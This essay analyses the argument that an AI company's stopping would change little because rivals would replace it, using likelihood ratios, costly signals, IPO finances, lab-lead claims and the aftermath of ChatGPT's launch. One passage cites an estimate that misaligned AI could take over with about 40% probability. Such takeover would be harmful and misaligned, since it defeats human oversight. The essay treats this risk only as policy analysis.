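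Private documents can expose a lie if someone says one thing in private and another in public, but they're much less useful for detecting self-deception. Altman made the replacement argument privately in a 2015 email to Musk, before OpenAI existed. That is some evidence that he believed it and didn't invent it later for the public. But he was proposing to build AI in the same email, so we can't tell from it whether he would have found the argument as convincing if he had wanted to do something else.

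Paying people to be accurate can reduce motivated reasoning, which is partly why Falk and colleagues paid participants for correct guesses about the others. AI executives have no such incentive when they estimate a rival's progress, and overestimating it may even help them raise money.

How someone responds to new evidence can be more revealing. A liar can keep repeating that a rival is three months behind as long as the audience doesn't know better. Someone deceiving herself has to find the claim plausible, so she will struggle to keep believing it once good public measurements put the gap at two years. If she wants to continue anyway, Kunda's account suggests that she will look for another respectable reason, such as the danger that the rival will steal her company's models.

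## When does a speaker's financial interest count against the argument?

Wilma, a director of an American coal company, says that reports about acid rain are greatly exaggerated and that fixing the problem would cost too much. Bob points out where she works and says we shouldn't take her argument at face value. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, think Bob's remark is reasonable, particularly if Wilma hadn't mentioned her job. But they warn that people easily give such remarks too much weight and treat them as refutations.

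An ad hominem attacks the speaker instead of the argument. Textbooks usually call an ad hominem that alleges self-interest "circumstantial". Krabbe and Walton call it the bias type, and keep "circumstantial" for the charge that someone's conduct contradicts what they say. AI executives hear both charges. "You only warn about China because you own shares" alleges bias, and "you call AI deadly, but you build it" alleges inconsistency.

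Neither charge shows that the executive is wrong. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, gives the example of a parent who smokes and tells her child that smoking is unhealthy. The child dismisses her argument. The child has a reason to doubt the parent's sincerity, but any evidence she has of diseased lungs is as good as it was before. Walton suggests asking whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the critic is concluding that the speaker is less credible or that the claim is false. The critic can reasonably conclude only that the speaker is less credible.

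In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock thinks that people who point out a speaker's financial interest seldom conclude from it that the argument is wrong. A Canadian scientist had told an audience that almost all criticisms of climate predictions were "backed by people with much to lose". When Hitchcock suggested to him that such remarks are warnings to scrutinise the critics' arguments carefully, the scientist said that was exactly his point. Hitchcock may be too generous to people who argue about AI on social media, but a warning to scrutinise the argument is the right use of such a remark.

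If Wilma changed sides and said acid rain was a serious problem, critics could instead ask why she works for a coal company. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser dilemma, after the scholar who pointed it out to them. The head of an AI company faces the same dilemma, since people can call him greedy if he wants to continue and a hypocrite if he wants to slow down. Krabbe and Walton would let the charge shift the burden of proof but not end the discussion. Wilma can meet that burden by citing an independent agency's investigation, so nobody has to rely on her word.

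### Which premises rest on the speaker's word?

A speaker's financial interest matters only when we have to take a premise on trust. Anyone can look up public test scores, for example, so it doesn't matter if a paid lobbyist cites them. The replacement argument usually contains some premises that anyone can check and some that we have to take on trust.

| Claim | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
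|---|---|---|
| A rival will soon match us | Tests of both companies' public models | The strength of our unreleased model |
| The rival is less careful | Published safety policies, known incidents | What we have heard about its internal practices |
| The rival won't slow down if we stop | How it has reacted to earlier delays | What its executives have told us in private |
| Our own system is safe enough | Independent tests, if we allow them | The results of our internal tests |

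The third claim is a prediction, so a speaker could be completely honest about it and still be wrong. But an executive who has talked to his rivals may know more about it than the rest of us.

### How much is the speaker's word worth?

We can measure the support a statement gives to a claim with a likelihood ratio. This is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false. Bayes' theorem then gives

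odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an AI company would say "our rivals will not stop" with probability 0.95 if this were true and 0.90 if it were false. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who thought the claim 50% likely before hearing the company should now think it 51% likely. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.)

The company's interest makes its statement almost worthless as evidence that rivals won't stop, but doesn't make it evidence that they would. That would require a ratio below 1, meaning the company is more likely to say rivals won't stop when they would than when they wouldn't. A listener who concludes from the statement that rivals would stop is making as big a mistake as one who simply believes it.

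Now suppose the same company says its rivals would stop if it did, which takes away its best excuse for continuing. The company would say this with probability 0.30 if the claim were true and 0.05 if the claim were false.

| What the company does | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says rivals will not stop | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
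| Says rivals would stop | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% |

The second statement is strong evidence even though the company would usually keep quiet about it. American courts use similar reasoning when they admit some second-hand testimony because the original statement was so damaging to the speaker that the speaker probably believed it.

We learn more when a company doesn't use a convenient argument than when it does. With the same figures, the probability that a company doesn't say "our rivals will not stop" is 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.10 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, so silence lowers a 50% belief in the claim to 33%.

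Hearing the same statement from more AI companies adds little evidence. If ten companies made it independently, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 1.7, which would raise a 50% belief to 63%. But AI companies share the same financial interest and read the same reports about one another, so the belief should end up much closer to 51%.

Only the two probabilities matter, so we don't need to know whether the speaker is lying or engaged in motivated reasoning. A large financial stake also doesn't always justify heavily discounting what the speaker says. An executive with billions at stake has good reason to report revenue accurately in a share prospectus, because investors can sue over false statements. He risks much less by exaggerating a rival's recklessness in a speech. If we ignored everyone with a stake, we would exclude most of the people who have seen the unreleased models.

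### Drug trials and jars of coins

Medical researchers have measured how much a study's findings can vary with who pays for it. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed drug and medical device studies for Cochrane, a non-profit network that assesses medical evidence. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results on effectiveness about 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions about 1.34 times as often. The flaws in method that standard checks detect didn't explain the difference.

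The sponsor of a drug trial can get a good result without faking data. It can compare its drug with too small a dose of a competitor's, or choose the outcome on which its drug does best. Likewise, an AI company that wants a rival to look close can choose a test on which its model and the rival's score about the same.

A favourable result from a sponsored study is weaker evidence than one from an independent study, but still well worth reading. In an invented example, half of all new drugs work, and independent trials favour 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. A favourable independent trial then raises our confidence in a drug from 50% to 80%. If sponsored trials favour 90% and 40%, a favourable one raises our confidence to only 69%. The sponsored trials in this example give favourable results 1.3 times as often as the independent ones, close to the difference Lundh and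 colleagues found. We should discount a chief executive's remarks about a competitor more heavily because, unlike trials, they have no published methods and no regulators examining them.

Making speakers declare their interests may not be enough to protect listeners. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in a 2005 paper, "The Dirt on Coming Clean". Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins they had seen briefly from a distance, with advice from someone who had seen it up close. The guessers earned more for accuracy, but some advisers earned more when the guess was high. When the experimenters disclosed this conflict, the advisers exaggerated more. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they did worse than guessers who hadn't been told about the conflict.

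The advisers may have expected the guessers to discount their advice and tried to offset that, or felt that it was acceptable to mislead people who had been warned. We can know that someone has an interest without knowing how far to adjust for it. The guessers also had no other way to check the advice. A congressional committee that hears about an unreleased model can ask for independent tests, which would help it more than a declaration of shareholdings.

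### The money at stake

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in the largest stock-market debut on record. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the shares sold for $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion from a private sale of shares to other companies. The valuation was about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar securities, or about $1.1 trillion without them.

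Most of the money went to the company, but the seven founders, including Amodei, sold about 23.6 million shares, worth just under $2 billion at that price. They still hold far more, as Reuters calculated that they together owned about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026)). The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, at $97.17 (WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026)), which made the founders about $25 billion richer on paper.

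Anthropic's contracts may matter even more than its founders' wealth. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports that Anthropic had committed to about $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion was due within a year, while sales in October were running at $81 billion a year. If Anthropic stopped developing new models, it could keep selling the old ones, but it might lose customers while still owing these payments.

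But outside shareholders can't easily force Anthropic's founders to continue. A company that the founders control has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust can elect most of the board. If Anthropic's leaders ever say that the stock market left them no choice, these arrangements will count against that claim.

OpenAI was still privately owned. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. By late October it was seeking about $30 billion more at $1.25 trillion, after earlier discussing $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI shifts valuation to $1.25 trillion as funding talks near final stage* (Ghaffary and Torrence, 2026). Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. But a chief executive also has power and a reputation to lose if his company stops, so shareholdings don't fully measure his interest. If they did, Altman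 would have been a much more credible witness then than Amodei is now.

Many of the companies that invest in AI developers or supply them have a financial stake too. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic, and Google, which competes with Anthropic, owned 13.7%. The private buyers included Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, which sell the chips and computing power that AI developers need. When any of these companies says that America must not slow down, the claim deserves the same discount.

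### Signals that cost something

A speaker who wants people to believe him despite his interest can do something that would be expensive if he didn't mean it. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies this idea to AI. CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The report defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if they back down. CSET distinguishes four ways of sending one:

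- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model before release.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start and can't be recovered, like the cost of building a testing facility.
- Installment costs fall due over time, as when a developer agrees to continuing checks on its systems or an account of how it uses its chips.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender can earn them back. Research that makes models easier to interpret is an example, since it may also make them better products.

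The fourth kind is weak evidence that a company cares about safety when a company that cared only about profit would make the same investment. Promises are also weak evidence if nobody would notice or mind when a company broke them. The three authors counted Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude as an installment cost because the company gave up the advantages of an early release.

Suppose a developer deposits $5 billion, which it will lose if it trains a larger model before independent testers approve, and being believed is worth $2 billion to it in goodwill. A developer that intends to wait gains by making the deposit, because it expects to get the money back. One that intends to go ahead anyway wouldn't make the deposit, because it would lose $5 billion for $2 billion of goodwill. A costly signal like this is therefore good evidence of what the developer intends at the time,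 but it may not bind the developer later. If going ahead early became worth $50 billion, even a developer that had meant to wait might give up the deposit.

OpenAI's delayed stock-market listing is weaker evidence of its sincerity about safety than it may look. Altman said the company was unlikely to list in 2026 and that focusing on safety was more important for now, according to Mint's *OpenAI eyes $1.2 trillion valuation in fresh funding round*. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, since it was negotiating to raise private money at a valuation nearly 50% higher than in March, and technology shares were falling in October. Anthropic's decision to list is little evidence about its sincerity either, because a company that truly believed a less careful rival would overtake it would want the money as much as one that used the rival as an excuse.

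CSET also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A billion-dollar sacrifice is less than a tenth of one percent of Anthropic's valuation at its listing, so it is less impressive than it sounds.

### Researchers who gave up money

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that employees had to stay for six months before they could keep any of their shares, so he left with none. He had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

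Jacob Coxon would only have had to stay another two months, so his resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said. He still owned OpenAI shares, which might have given him a reason to attack a competitor, but he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). His post drew more than 115 million views in about a day and made him famous, though he could hardly have counted on that.

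Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected his refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep his shares, but his refusal is still evidence that he was sincere, because he expected the loss when he refused.

Such resignations show that someone is sincere, but not that he is right. If a company has 3,000 employees, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving up money to quit over fears that are in fact groundless, the chance that at least one will do it is 95%. If the fears were well founded and each employee's chance were one in 200, at least one resignation would be nearly certain. The likelihood ratio for at least one resignation is therefore about 1.05, as poor as the ratio for the company that says its rivals won't stop. The number of resignations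 would be better evidence, since we'd expect about three if the fears were groundless and 15 if they were well founded. These figures are invented too, but they illustrate why a single dramatic departure can't settle whether AI is dangerous.

Coxon's account from inside is more useful. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, which is easier to believe because it weakens his own case. He also wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but keep building AI because they believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves (Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates the post at length). This is the replacement argument. Coxon rejects it but thinks his former colleagues sincerely believe it. However, he also told Mills about what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify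 pushing ahead. If he is right, many people at Anthropic are sincere but overestimate their rivals.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and hadn't resigned, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's admission is hard to explain as advertising. Sceptics sometimes treat talk of dangerous AI that way because a dangerous product sounds powerful, but a company about to sell shares gains little when a senior researcher says it has no plan.

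## Can a company lead the field and still be replaceable?

An AI company wants customers and investors to believe it is ahead. When critics ask it to stop, it can answer with the replacement argument, that stopping would change little. The first test is whether a company makes both claims, and whether both can be true.

Suppose a company says its nearest rival is a year behind. If the company stops, comparable systems should arrive about a year later, give or take the delay formula's other adjustments. The company then can't call itself replaceable without explaining why a year's delay wouldn't matter. But if the rival is only two weeks behind, the company can lead the field and still be replaceable.

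So a company that makes both claims has to say either that its lead is short or that the delay would be worth very little. Amodei used to doubt the value of delay. In his September 2026 essay, he writes that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He can still say that a two-month delay would achieve little, but he can no longer say that delay is worthless.

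### Ahead in what?

Some claims to lead are irrelevant to whether a company is replaceable. In December 2025, Amodei thought Anthropic could overtake OpenAI as the largest AI company by revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares, credits Claude with "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Both claims are about sales, and neither shows how long a rival would need to build a model as capable as Claude.

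Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google says Gemini 4 Neon, which it released in November 2026, ranks first on an index of coding agents. That claim is about capability at only one kind of work, and we can't tell from the ranking how many months behind the others are.

A lead too short to matter for safety can still be worth a lot of money. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts that quarter's revenue at $16.8 billion, so the new models brought in more than $13 billion in three months. When customers move to new models that quickly, a company has good reason to advertise a lead of a few weeks.

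Amodei has made claims of both kinds within a few weeks. On 21 October 2026, he answered a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer. One was holding back Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. He wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

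The table pairs claims like these. An empty cell doesn't mean the company has never made such a claim, so the table can't show that Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta is more consistent than the other two.

| Company | Claims to lead | Claims that restraint would be futile |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Launch announcement, September 2026: GPT-6 Astra is state of the art in cybersecurity, among other fields | Altman's email to Musk, May 2015: could anyone stop humanity from developing AI? "Almost definitely not" |
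| Anthropic | Amodei, quoted by Constantin, October 2026: a "several-month model lead" | Amodei, September 2026: not building "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" |
| Anthropic | Prospectus, October 2026: the "fastest enterprise adoption" of any technology | Amodei, November 2026: a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" |
| Google DeepMind | Google, cited by Freedom Bunker, November 2026: Gemini 4 Neon ranks first on a coding index | |
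| xAI | | |
| Meta | | |

OpenAI's two statements don't show much, because they are eleven years apart and Altman wrote his before the company existed. Amodei's are closer together, but he is rejecting a general halt to AI development, and doesn't say that nothing would change if Anthropic alone withdrew.

Amodei's reasons for calling stopping "undesirable" also go beyond rivals. Besides the danger from authoritarian states, he cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. The last two would be reasons to continue even if every rival agreed to stop. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, rivals can't be Anthropic's only reason for continuing.

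### What holding back Mythos says about Anthropic's lead

In his November essay, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Does that contradict the "several-month" lead he claimed in October?

The two claims probably don't conflict. "Several" may be a little more than "a few", but the October claim was about February 2026, when Anthropic first had models of the Mythos class. Anthropic didn't make them generally available until June, so it could have had an unusually long lead in February and given up most of it by waiting.

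The Mythos story is harder to reconcile with the view that one company's restraint is futile. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints Amodei's full reply, in which he says that because Anthropic waited, many companies secured their systems before models with such hacking abilities became widely available. If the nearest rival was six months behind, waiting four months kept these models from the public for four extra months. If the rival was three months behind and released its own model at once, the delay was three months. Either way, on Amodei's account, the delay did some good.

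He wrote this in defense of his company and gave no figure for how many companies had used the time. But he can't offer Mythos as proof of responsibility and also treat a few months' delay as worthless. He can reasonably distinguish holding back a finished model from stopping, because a company that holds one back keeps its staff and goes on developing the next. That distinction supports delaying releases, though, so a company that accepts it can't use the replacement argument to justify releasing each model as soon as it is ready.

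Amodei writes in November that Anthropic can influence other companies more when it leads, but he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, a leader that stopped would slow its rivals as well as remove its own models. This makes *s* larger in the delay formula, and Anthropic less replaceable than its lead alone suggests.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus describes a company that could easily lose its place. It warns that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", as TechCentral.ie reports, and that Anthropic's safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious competitors. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it won't slow the frontier on its own and that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI.

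This fits the November essay's description of companies only a few months apart. But a prospectus has to warn investors about what could go wrong, and a warning that models "may" become more alike isn't an estimate of how alike they are now. Anthropic could have had a six-month lead and still included the same warning.

Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, found that the company had presented a training delay in two ways, and complained of "same fact, two audiences". Anthropic's prospectus listed as a risk that the company had recently delayed training a new model by more than a month. In November, Amodei presented a delay of at least six weeks as evidence of the company's commitment to safety.

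That is consistent, since a delay can be bad for shareholders and good for safety. A delay that cost shareholders nothing would be weak evidence of the company's sincerity. The November essay calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and Anthropic would risk losing nearly half of a three-month lead. But if OpenAI and Google keep going, six weeks without training at Anthropic may barely delay the most dangerous systems, so everyone else may gain little.

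### "On the cutting edge"

OpenAI's 2018 Charter says the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone "would be insufficient". That means being near the front, but not necessarily first. The Charter also says that OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build safe AGI, and its assist clause promises to stop competing with a careful rival that gets close to AGI first. So in 2018 OpenAI described itself as replaceable by a careful developer.

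OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra called the model state of the art, which goes further than the Charter requires. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later the same month, and by late October one blogger, thezvi, thought it was clearly the best model available, at least for the moment. If the lead really does change within weeks, OpenAI can advertise its model as the best in the world and still be right that a rival will soon match it. OpenAI would fail the test if it also told investors that nobody could catch up for years.

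The cutting-edge argument is weak in a different way, because no measurement of a company's gap to its rivals could count against continuing. On this argument, a company that is behind must catch up to have any influence, and one that is ahead must stay there.

Calvin criticized Anthropic for a similar remark. He said that after the AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House, the company had said "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled this and two other matters better, but in his reply he still called the company's strategy "hugely more effective" at the frontier. In a footnote to the November essay, however, he makes a much weaker claim, that the strategy also works "to some extent", though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If a company in second place can still have some influence, Anthropic could give up a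 month or two of its lead without losing its reason to exist.

### Which rival?

In November, Amodei argued against a pause partly on the grounds that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If Anthropic alone stopped, though, its nearest remaining competitor would be American. In early 2025, he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that until recently only three to five companies could build frontier models, all of them in the United States. China's DeepSeek was the first exception. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) listed five American contenders that September: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. A year later, *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, Reuters) described Anthropic as fighting OpenAI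 for the lead.

The nearest rival depends on who stops. The November essay puts American companies rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which gives this picture:

| Who stops | Nearest rival still going | How far behind, on Amodei's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | Another American company | Rarely more than a few months |
| Every American company | A Chinese developer | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

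It is a mistake to combine the short gap from the first row with the authoritarian government from the second. Doing so can suggest that China would be in front within a few months if Anthropic stopped, which neither row supports. Anyone making an honest case for Anthropic continuing alone has to explain what would be wrong with OpenAI or Google leading instead.

Amodei may have meant a pause by all American companies, in which case China is the right rival to worry about. But then his argument doesn't explain why Anthropic itself should continue, and it doesn't rule out a short pause. If China is nine months behind and gains nothing extra from the pause, American companies could all stop for three months and still be six months ahead.

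In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues for using the American lead to pause AI research as soon as possible, which would gain time and show China that America is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Like Amodei, he thinks the lead is short, but he takes this as a reason to seek a deal quickly.

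Amodei could fairly reply that if American companies withdrew one after another, each having decided that its own withdrawal couldn't help China, they could together give China the lead. A company might also think that its staff and computing power help keep America ahead even when another American company leads. Both are reasons to consider China when deciding whether to stop alone, but the speaker has to include them in the argument because they depend on what the other American companies would do.

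### Replaceable in capability, but not in conduct

According to the replacement argument, if the company stopped, a rival would take its place, and the result would be about the same or worse. Which of these is true depends on whether the rival is about as careful as the company or less careful. Someone who tells the public that the company is unusually responsible, and then tells a critic that stopping would make no difference, is assuming both that the rival is less careful and that it is about as careful.

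Anthropic claims to be unusual. Its prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, describes a "different approach from that of a typical company". The best defence of such a company is that rivals can match what its models do but won't take the same care with them. For example, a rival could build a model as capable as Mythos and release it the day it finished testing. Amodei makes this defence when he writes that, with so many developers able to build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously".

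RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the defence with numbers. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if somebody else does. Stopping is then safer only if the delay removes more than 20 percentage points of risk, which is almost 7 points a month for a three-month delay. If the chance with somebody else were 78%, less than 1 point a month would be enough.

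So the defence works only if the company is much safer than whoever would replace it, and outsiders can't take its word for that. Someone who compares Anthropic with its least careful competitor also has to explain why that competitor, rather than Google, would take its place.

Amodei says his strategy is to improve how the whole industry behaves, which he calls a "race to the top". He says it isn't to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, which is what Dearnaley assumes Anthropic wants to do. Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that rivals can adopt them. When people choose to work there because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies followed within months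 after Anthropic published its safety framework.

That evidence comes from the person with the most to gain from it, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for staff. However, the better it works, the more careful rivals become, and the less harm Anthropic would do by leaving the field to them. Amodei can reply that rivals would become less careful again without Anthropic to compete with. If so, Anthropic's good influence is less lasting than he suggests. Publicly stopping might also influence rivals, perhaps more than a safety paper would.

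Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave estimates that suggest how much a careful company could achieve with a short lead. Responding to *The Adolescence of Technology*, an earlier essay by Amodei, he put the overall chance that AI with goals its developers didn't intend will take over at about 40%, and at perhaps 20% in a world where Anthropic had a three-month lead, which he considered optimistic. These are personal judgments, and the lead may not account for the whole difference, since a world in which Anthropic leads might be safer for other reasons. He thought a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, would reduce the risk substantially further, but didn't expect anyone to have one.

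Greenblatt also doubted that America or China could keep a meaningful lead without much better computer security, because the most capable attackers could steal the leader's models. If a thief can catch up overnight, the leading company has no extra months in which to be careful.

His estimate is bad news for a company that hopes to make AI safe with a three-month lead, but it should also worry people who want the company to stop. If three months are too few for a careful leader to solve the safety problem, three months of delay probably won't solve it either, so critics can't dismiss the lead as useless and then count the same three months as a great benefit of stopping. Likewise, a company that says its lead gives it time to be careful has to accept that a few months of delay would matter too. It might answer that safety researchers can use those months better if it keeps training new models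 for them to study, but they could also spend the time studying the models it already has.

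## Did ChatGPT's launch speed up rival developers?

Step 3 of the replacement argument is that a rival won't slow down if we stop, which treats the rival's speed as fixed. If that were true of AI companies in general, we'd also expect them to react little to one another's launches. ChatGPT's launch is the best case for checking this because reporters closely followed its effects on other companies, and several of the people involved later testified under oath.

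OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and expected so little of it that staff called it a low-key research preview. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, testified in 2026 that the directors learned of the launch from social media, Daily Journal reports. She testified in a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and Brockman of secretly turning a nonprofit into a moneymaking business. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

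Other companies reacted within weeks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| By 22 December 2022 | The New York Times reports a "code red" at Google |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft announces that it will invest billions more in OpenAI |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces its own chatbot, Bard |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches a Bing chatbot that uses OpenAI's technology |
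| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases Claude |
| 16 March 2023 | Baidu, China's largest search company, presents Ernie Bot |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to its first public users |
| 20 April 2023 | Google announces the merger of its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind |

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, "upended" the work of numerous teams in response to ChatGPT, according to a New York Times report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). He also called in the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for several meetings about speeding up its AI work, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*. Pichai later said he wasn't the one who used the phrase "code red", but Fortune (2023) points out that he didn't deny a code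 red had happened.

Microsoft wanted this reaction from Google. Three days after the Bing launch, Bove (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*, reported Nadella's remark about Google: "I want people to know that we made them dance." Later that year Nadella called his challenge "exuberance" because Bing had taken little of Google's search business (The Decoder, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search*, 2023). His boast was premature about the market, but Google had certainly responded.

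When people say that ChatGPT started a race, they may mean that companies released products earlier, that those companies got more money and staff, or that AI capabilities advanced faster. Any of these could have happened without the others. They also differ in how much they matter for safety, because releasing a chatbot built on an existing model brings dangerous systems only slightly closer.

### Products that came out earlier

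By December 2022, Google had already developed a conversational model, LaMDA, which it showed in May 2021, and a larger model, PaLM, which it described in April 2022. It hadn't released either to the general public.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, so researchers can compare models that never took the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded, describes the method. Google's PaLM scores 114.6 on the index, and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, scores 118.6. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so Google may have had a model about as good as GPT-3.5 eight months before ChatGPT launched.

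Google waited largely to protect its reputation. In December 2022 CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because people expect to be able to trust Google's answers. Two months later Google announced Bard. Its models can't have improved much in that time, but waiting had become riskier. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg then reported that Google wanted to put generative AI in every service with more than a billion users within months.

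Pichai said at a conference in October 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later if OpenAI hadn't gone first. He has an interest in making Google look nearly ready at the time, so ChatGPT may have sped up Google's launch by more than that.

OpenAI had let outside developers build on GPT-3.5 since March 2022, but that did not prompt a code red at Google. ChatGPT put a version of the same model behind a free and simple chat page, and within a month Google was reorganising. So Google seems to have reacted much more to ChatGPT's popularity than to any new capability. This is a problem for the replacement argument, because a company alone decides how and when to present its product.

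Anthropic's case is different because the company had chosen to hold Claude back until the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models shrank. Other companies' releases shrank that gap, so by Anthropic's own account, its release depended on its rivals. Claude came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, but Anthropic also needed revenue by then and might have released Claude in 2023 anyway.

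Other developers were also working on chatbots. Meta had released one, BlenderBot 3, in August 2022. Two weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Meta put out Galactica, a model for scientists, and withdrew the public demo after three days because the model made up facts. Without ChatGPT, another chatbot might have become popular in 2023. The launch probably brought Google's and Anthropic's products forward by months, and it's hard to argue that the effect was years.

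### More money and more people

Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI by early 2023 and was targeting a return of $92 billion in its planning documents from that time, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The article also quotes Nadella's testimony that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk". ChatGPT's launch does not account for all of the $13 billion, since part of it dates from 2019. In October 2022, a month before the launch, the Wall Street Journal also reported that Microsoft was in advanced talks to invest more.

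Company accounts suggest that after ChatGPT's launch, technology companies first changed what they bought and later raised their total spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about the same on buildings and equipment in 2023 ($32.3 billion) as in 2022 ($31.5 billion), then raised its spending to $52.5 billion in 2024. But sales of data-centre products at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, rose from $3.6 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2023 to $18.4 billion in the same quarter a year later.

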